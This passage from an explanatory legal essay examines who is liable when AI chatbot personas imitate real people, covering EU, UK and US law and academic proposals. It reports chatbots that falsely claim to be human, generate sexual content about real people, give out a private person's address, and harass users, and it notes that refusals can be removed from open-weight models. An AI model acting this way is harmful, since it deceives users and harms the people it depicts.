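Lawyers disagree about whether the DSA's exemption could protect a site from claims under the GDPR. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reads *Russmedia* as ruling this out. Woods is less certain, because the DSA does not repeat the directive's exclusion for data protection and is only "without prejudice" to the GDPR. The GDPR, in turn, is without prejudice to the directive's hosting rules. Each law leaves the other intact, so a court may have to decide again which one prevails.

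The DSA also forbids EU countries from making hosts monitor everything they store. The CJEU said that the duties in *Russmedia* do not amount to general monitoring, but as Woods points out, it did not explain how a site could find sensitive data without scanning every post.

The exemption is harder to apply to chatbots in the first place, because it covers the storage of information "provided by" a user. The persona's name, photograph and greeting meet that description. A generated reply usually doesn't, because the company's model wrote it. The company could argue, as under Section 230, that the reply depends on what users typed. But if that were enough, the exemption would cover almost anything the model wrote at a user's request.

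The CJEU's earlier decisions also make the exemption hard to claim for replies. In 2014 the court held that a newspaper publisher could not use the exemption for its own website, because the publisher knew what it was posting and controlled it. A persona site knows less than a newspaper about what it publishes, because it doesn't read each reply beforehand, but it chooses the model and sets the filters. In the Munich ruling on Google's AI search summaries, the court took a similar view of authorship. The CJEU has yet to decide the question, but the better reading is that the DSA protects a site from liability for the persona's page but not for its replies.

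### The European Commission's investigation of Grok

The DSA has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal material. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it was investigating whether X had done this when it added Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

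This approach avoids the argument over who made each picture. The Commission could fine X for failing to prepare for foreseeable requests even if the users who made them were mainly to blame. But the fine would not go to Ashley St. Clair or anyone else in the pictures.

X had some warning that regulators were interested in Grok. The Commission had asked the company about it on 19 September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. X's €120 million fine that December was for other breaches, namely deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

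In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The duty to assess risks would have little effect if platforms could leave chatbots out of their reports.

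The investigation was still open in early December 2026. Politis' *'X' Rated* explains that the Commission can end it with a finding of non-compliance or accept promises from X to fix the problems. While the Commission's case is open, national regulators can't enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches.

Another case suggests that the Grok decision could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached a preliminary finding about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did not properly assess scammers' tactics, including AI-made imitations of public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

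These stricter rules probably wouldn't apply to Character.AI, whose worldwide audience is well below the EU threshold.

### Disclosure and labels under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, which use one. Someone who uses an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer, so Ilse's fan would probably have no duties under the act. The persona site could be a provider, a deployer or both.

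*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gave older systems more time to mark their output and added a ban on nudification systems. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time does not apply to the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
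|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Add a machine-readable mark to AI output | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those on the market before August |
| Ban on nudification systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |

The first rule, which matters most for a text persona, requires a site to tell people that they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it, unless this is already obvious. A banner at the start of the chat might be enough even if the character later insists that it is human, as the Oscar Wilde persona did. A strict regulator could argue that the disclosure isn't clear if the chatbot contradicts it.

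Deepfake labels cover images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. They would apply to Ilse's cloned voice but not to typed messages in her style. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the machine-readable marks as a way to make AI content easier to detect. The marks could help another site recognise a generated picture of Ilse, though a person looking at it might not see them.

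None of these transparency rules requires Ilse's consent. A site could disclose that it uses AI, label her voice as artificial, mark every file and still offer an explicit imitation of her. The disclosures might weaken a defamation claim, as OpenAI's warnings did in *Walters*.

### The ban on nudification systems

The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

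Under the provisions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

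If a stranger asks the receptionist's persona for a nude and the site's image model makes one, the site is probably breaking the ban, unless the stranger got around good filters. The European ban allows for safeguards and consent, so it avoids two of the main objections to Minnesota's law.

The ban also covers audio, unlike the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's law. A sex scene in the receptionist's cloned voice could therefore fall within it, though the same scene in text almost certainly would not. It is less clear how the ban applies to bikini pictures like those Grok made. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The final version may clarify this.

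The stranger is probably not a deployer if he wanted the picture for himself, so punishing him would be a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing certain sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A one-person site with a turnover of €200,000 would risk a fine of at most €14,000. The lower limit protects small businesses from ruin, but it also applies to many uncensored sites. Regulators may achieve more by ordering such systems off the market, if they can reach the people who run them.

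A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too early to judge the ban. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading on their platforms. Limiting that spread could reduce the apps' audience even if their owners are hard to find. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it has not yet shown that it can enforce the DSA against X.

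### Denmark's proposed right to one's likeness

Denmark has proposed using copyright law to give everyone control over digital imitations of themselves. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, anyone who makes such an imitation available to others would need the person's consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death.

On 1 June 2026, IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advisory service, described the proposal as a draft planned to take effect on 1 July. There appears to be no official confirmation that the Danish parliament has adopted it, so its final wording and start date remain uncertain.

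The draft would exempt imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or social criticism, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A satirical Ilse persona would probably be lawful, but one that convincingly told fans to send money might not be.

A persona creator who published Ilse's cloned voice without permission would break the rule. The platform would come under pressure mainly through the DSA, because the imitation would be illegal material that she could report. Her notice would be simpler than one about defamation, since she would not have to show that the persona said anything false. Stoneslaw's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes* explains that the proposal includes no special right to compensation, so she would have to seek money under Denmark's general civil law.

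If the Danish draft has no condition about commercial value, it would protect a family like Jennifer Crecente's more than Texas law does. It still might not have covered her persona, because an unaltered photograph isn't a digital imitation and a typed biography probably isn't one either.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain has taken a different approach to who provides a chatbot's replies. On 8 November 2024, days after learning of the Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey personas, the communications regulator Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). The letter states that a site which lets users create chatbots and make them available to others is a "user-to-user service" under the Online Safety Act, and that this includes sites with tools for imitating real people. Any text, images or videos that these chatbots create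 count as "user-generated content".

In an American lawsuit, that classification would support a platform's Section 230 defence, but in Britain it brings the platform under regulation. The platform must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and make reporting easy. A company can't avoid these duties by arguing that no human wrote the reply.

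The act mainly deals with illegal content and material that harms children, so it doesn't forbid impersonation in general. A persona that gave strangers a woman's address to help them harass her would probably contain illegal content. The Molly Russell persona was distressing, but it is much less clear that its content was illegal. Ofcom can fine a company that neglects its duties, but the person depicted doesn't receive the money.

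The rule for user-made chatbots also depends on whether other people can use them. A persona that only its creator can open may fall outside it, as may role-play with a company's own assistant, like Vanniall's test. Other parts of the act can still cover such services. For example, a tool that can generate pornographic images must use effective age checks, but those protect children, not the person in the picture.

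Ofcom has since repeated that the act covers AI-generated content that users share, according to the law firm Wiggin. In January 2026 it opened its own investigation into the undressed images that Grok made, SCL reports. Britain has also created criminal offences of making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police guidance on them.

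*Russmedia* does not bind UK courts because the CJEU decided it after Brexit, but judges may take it into account. Woods notes that an older case in Northern Ireland suggested that the hosting exemption could apply to data protection claims. If the receptionist lived in Belfast rather than Cluj, the persona site would have a better chance of relying on that exemption than Russmedia did.

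## Proposals for dividing responsibility

Courts and legislatures have so far held different parties responsible for similar conduct. American prosecutors convicted James Florence, who created the chatbots in his case. The CJEU held a website responsible for an anonymous user's advertisement, and Minnesota's law penalises whoever controls the tool. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed more general rules. Some place responsibility first on the person who chose the victim, and others on the platform that ignored a complaint or the company that designed the system. A few would divide responsibility among all of them.

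### The person who chose the victim

People who want to hold the creator responsible first argue that nobody would have impersonated Ilse Marrow if the fan hadn't typed her name. The same software serves millions of users who want to talk to a pirate or a maths tutor. Mike Masnick has long taken this view of online tools in general, and xAI relies on it in its lawsuit against Terry Harwood. The rule also protects harmless speech, because a company that risks a lawsuit over every persona may ban all impressions. A creator can avoid being sued by not imitating real people.

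Victims often can't find the creator or get any money from him. Supporters of creator liability reply that the law should make creators easier to identify, perhaps with subpoenas like those in the NO FAKES Act, rather than make someone else pay. That is a good answer for a stalker like Florence, but it is less convincing for Ilse's fan, who wrote one flirtatious line and never saw the explicit messages that the model sent to strangers. Making him pay for all of them would be harsh even if he were rich and easy to find.

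### The platform that ignored a complaint

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that Section 230 does not protect text that a company's own model composes, and that a general disclaimer does not excuse a damaging falsehood about a real person. But a public figure must prove actual malice, which is hard because usually nobody at the company has seen the statement. Volokh therefore proposed that once someone tells the company that its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood, the company should take reasonable steps to block it. Judge Adams reasoned similarly when she accepted that Robert Starbuck's letters to Google might help show malice.

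Removal on complaint does little for someone who doesn't know that a persona of her exists. A persona nobody has noticed may do little damage to a singer's reputation, but a chatbot can give a woman's address to a dangerous stranger without her ever hearing of it. In addition to removal on complaint, Volokh would let private people with provable losses sue over careless design, for example if a company failed to check whether a quotation was real.

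### The company that designed the system

In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Nina Brown, who teaches media law, argued that defamation law fits chatbots poorly because it depends on a publisher's state of mind. She proposed using product liability instead. The claimant would mainly have to show that the company could reasonably have designed a safer chatbot. The claim could succeed even if the claimant had not complained first and the conversation was private.

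However, a persona that flirts convincingly as Ilse is working as its makers intended. To call it defective, a judge may have to decide what a fictional character should be allowed to say. Judge Conway avoided this problem in *Garcia* by separating the app's features from the ideas it expressed. A supporter of Brown's approach could do the same, and ask only whether the site should have checked for consent before accepting a photograph, or whether it should have let its characters deny being software. The approach is weaker if the claimant objects mainly to what the persona said.

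In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley opposed blanket immunity for AI companies but warned judges to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. For example, if a persona site were liable for replies its model composed but not for replies its users scripted, it might invite creators to script more of them. That would lower the site's risk of lawsuits without helping Ilse.

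### Shares that match control

Kieserman and colleagues point out that a persona site's own model creates the risky material, whereas a conventional website hosts what its users create. They want companies to explain more about how their models and safety controls work. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) argues that responsibility currently "runs inversely to control", because companies run the systems while users bear the consequences. The paper is about people who use AI companions. The mismatch is greater for a person depicted by a persona, who has no control over it and never chose to use the service.

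American juries already divide blame by percentage in many injury cases. Suppose a jury awards Ilse $100,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the fan, 30% to the site and 20% to the model provider. If each defendant owes only its own share and the fan has no money, she collects $50,000. If the defendants are jointly liable, she can collect the full $100,000 from either company, which can then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. States differ on which rule applies.

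Control is also hard to measure. When Kieserman and colleagues gave personas conflicting ages, some answered with an age that nobody had typed. But an expert could help a court estimate control by running Ilse's persona many times with and without the word "flirty" and comparing the results, provided the company still had the same model.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a law professor, took an economic approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Judge Learned Hand had set out a related test in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

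The creator seems the obvious person to hold responsible, since he can prevent the harm by not making the persona, but damages will deter him only if he expects to pay them. If his persona would cause $4,000 of harm and there is a 1% chance that anyone will find him and collect the money, his expected cost is $40. Courts and legislators therefore have to consider what the companies could do.

Suppose unauthorised personas on one site cause $1 million of harm a year to celebrities and $2 million to private people. The site could filter names when users create personas, its voice supplier could check for consent, and its model provider could make the model refuse sexual output in a real person's name. All the numbers here are invented, and the costs of the safeguards include the harmless personas and conversations they would block by mistake.

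| Safeguard | Who provides it | Yearly cost | Harm to celebrities prevented | Harm to private people prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Site | $200,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| Voice consent check | Voice company | $150,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Refusal of sexual output | Model provider | $600,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Used alone, each safeguard would cost less than the harm it prevented. The name filter is the best value, at about 24 cents for each dollar of harm prevented, compared with 40 cents for the refusal and 50 cents for the voice check. But it would still leave $2.16 million of harm, nearly all of it to private people.

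The benefits can't be added together, because two safeguards may stop the same persona. If each one prevents the same proportion of whatever harm remains, adding the refusal to the filter would still prevent $1.08 million of harm, at a cost of $600,000. With both in place, the voice check would prevent only another $108,000, less than it costs. On these numbers, the law should put pressure on both the site and the model provider, but requiring all three safeguards would be wasteful.

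Which safeguards are worth their cost depends on whom the personas imitate. If they all imitated celebrities, only the name filter would be worthwhile. The filter would be nearly useless if they all imitated private people, because a name like "Sarah Miller" could belong to anyone. Either of the other safeguards would then be worthwhile on its own, though the kind of block that Drew Crecente requested may be a cheaper option.

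The cheapest place to act also depends on whether the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run or modify their own copy. A provider that rents access to its model can improve the refusal for every customer at once, but the provider of an open model can't recall the copies. CrushOn.ai, for example, used an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. Suppose the figures in the table describe all the sites using one open model. If copies with the refusal removed cause half the harm, the refusal prevents $750,000 of harm and is still worth its $600,000 cost. If they cause more than 60%, the refusal costs more than the harm it prevents, and the cheapest place to act is the site that chose the modified copy or the person who removed the refusal. The provider could have prevented all the harm by never releasing the model, but that would also have prevented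 all its harmless uses.

The economic test has two serious weaknesses: companies hold most of the information needed to estimate these numbers, and nobody can reliably put a price on sexual humiliation. A crude version might also imply that the dental receptionist should take her photographs off the internet, since that would take her almost no effort. An economist could answer that the burden would be very large if everyone had to do it, but a simpler answer is that she hasn't wronged anybody. The test is more useful for deciding which safeguards to require than who deserves blame.

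### Whom users blame

Research so far suggests that if one of these cases reaches a jury, the jurors may disagree about who is to blame, as the Character.AI users in Kieserman and colleagues' study did. Some creators in the study accepted the blame and took their personas offline to rework them. The researchers read 2,078 Reddit posts, mainly from seven forums about the service, but did not count how many users blamed each party, so it is unclear which opinion is most common.

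They also cite earlier research in which people blamed different parties depending on the setting. Customers tended to blame the company when a customer-service chatbot failed. After users provoked Microsoft's Tay into posting offensive messages in 2016, some of the public blamed the chatbot or those users. People in romantic relationships with Replika, a companion chatbot, tended to blame its developers when something went wrong.

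Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025, and a few described companies that blamed the customer. One participant had seen a lead developer tell people who complained that they must have brought up the unwanted subject themselves. Another complained to Replika, and a moderator told them they had probably tried to get around its restrictions. A third found that a service might refuse a request four times and accept it on the fifth, and suspected that its developers knew this. If that is common, a company could have trouble citing its refusals as proof of care. But the participants were volunteers from online AI companion communities, and 20 interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

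*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) is a much larger study, but it covers only Replika. It started with 154,315 Google Play Store reviews and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones of moderate length. An AI model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human reviewers confirmed 800. Users described persistent misbehaviour in 177 of the confirmed complaints (22%), and in 85 (11%) the chatbot's safety measures had failed despite users' attempts to control it. The complaints suggest that the user is often not the cause, but they don't show how to divide blame between a platform and a persona's creator, because Replika's own company designed the underlying character.

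All three studies concern people who chose to use a chatbot. None covers how people depicted by a persona assign blame, and those people might well be less forgiving of both the company and the creator.

### Developers and deployers in the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over harm the systems cause. In Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argues that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to "develop their products with safety in mind".

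The bill distinguishes developers, who design, produce, own or substantially modify an AI system, from deployers, who use or operate one. A developer is liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It is also strictly liable, however careful it was, if a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse. A claimant challenging the design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

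The bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress and damage to reputation, so it would help the people depicted more than ordinary product liability does. Claimants also wouldn't need to have bought anything from the developer. The receptionist could therefore argue that the site should have designed its characters to admit that they were software. The bill doesn't mention Section 230, so the site might still use that defence for material that came from the persona's creator.

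A deployer is liable in its own right only if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by deliberately misusing it. A use the developer intended doesn't count as misuse. Ilse's fan is probably a deployer, since he uses the site's software for his own purposes. The site could argue that he misused the software because its terms forbid impersonation. He could reply that the site listed celebrity personas in its search results, which suggests it intended this use. But the bill lets a court infer the intended use from a product's marketing only if the developer hasn't specified one, so the written ban might defeat his argument.

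Under the bill, if the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer who hasn't modified or misused the system. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable in its place. This substitute liability makes sense for a persona site that rents a model from a foreign company, but much less sense for a user. Read literally, the bill could make a fifteen-year-old creator liable for the faulty design of a site like Character.AI because the company went bankrupt. His right to recover the money from the company would be worth very little by then. Congress could fix this by limiting substitute liability to businesses.

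A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor "reasonably anticipated" it. Anyone who releases an open-weight model today can anticipate that somebody will remove its refusals, so a claimant could argue that Meta remains liable for an "uncensored" Llama, even though the senators presumably wrote the exception for such cases.

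The bill would also invalidate terms of service that rule out a particular court or unreasonably limit liability, so X's requirement that users sue in northern Texas might not survive. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could raise due process and fairness questions. A company can't redesign a product it released three years ago, but many of these claims would resemble ones that people can already bring under state law.

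Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no recorded votes on the bill. Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that also divides liability between operators and developers, but for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

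### The FTC's rule on impersonators and their suppliers

The Federal Trade Commission already bans the impersonation of businesses and government agencies. In March 2024 it proposed to extend the ban to anyone who "materially and falsely" poses as an individual in commerce, which would treat such impersonation as a kind of consumer fraud. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) includes fake social media accounts and dating profiles among its examples and confirms that the ban could cover cloned voices.

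Unlike the NO FAKES Act, this rule would apply to text. If a persona told paying users that it was really Ilse, the FTC could investigate even if the persona had no realistic face or voice. The rule probably wouldn't prohibit a clearly labelled parody or a persona used only by its creator, who would know it was fake. The FTC mentioned harm to impersonated people when it announced the proposal, but Ilse could not sue under the rule herself. Any compensation would go mainly to the users who had been fooled.

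The second part of the proposal would have covered anyone who provided goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that others would use them for unlawful impersonation. Legal Dive noted that such a provision could affect companies that provide AI tools. A persona site that had received Ilse's complaint would clearly have had reason to know. A site that had only processed the name of a world-famous singer might also have had reason to know, but that would be harder to prove.

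An earlier draft of the FTC's rule had no knowledge requirement for suppliers. Most of the 22 comments that discussed it supported liability for suppliers, but many wanted to protect companies that had unwittingly served a fraudster. The FTC added the requirement and pointed out that it already applied a similar standard to sellers of home insulation. Technology groups still objected. According to the Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), the Consumer Technology Association questioned whether the rule would oblige companies to police misuse and discourage useful products. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* supported a ban on supplying tools known to deceive consumers.

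In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time" and gave no detailed reasons. It kept the proposed ban on impersonating individuals, which even the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported, and scheduled a hearing for January 2025. The agency's 2026 agenda still lists the impersonation rule as a current rulemaking, but the FTC does not appear to have adopted the ban.

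The FTC can still pursue some suppliers under its general power to prevent deceptive practices. But because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it must use a much slower process to recover money without a specific rule. Its retreat from such a rule therefore matters most when a site has ignored complaints and the impersonator has disappeared.

### California's AB 316

California settled one narrow point with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and would stop Meta from blaming its model for what the celebrity bots did.

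*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that when an object causes harm, the law normally places responsibility on a person behind it, such as a manufacturer or an animal's owner. Some scholars think this becomes difficult when AI systems behave unpredictably, a worry that philosophers and lawyers call the "responsibility gap". A persona raises nearly the opposite problem, because the creator, the chat user, the site and the model provider all contributed and each can blame the others.

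Under AB 316, defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. A site sued over Ilse's persona could ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the fan. The law also applies to people who use an AI system, so the fan could not defend himself with the claim, implied by some creators' disclaimers, that the persona acted on its own. He could still argue that nobody would expect one flirtatious line to produce an explicit message.

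Congress might still change this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Whether the draft would displace California's AB 316 would depend on its final wording, since AB 316 mostly limits a defence against ordinary injury claims and places no new duty on AI companies.
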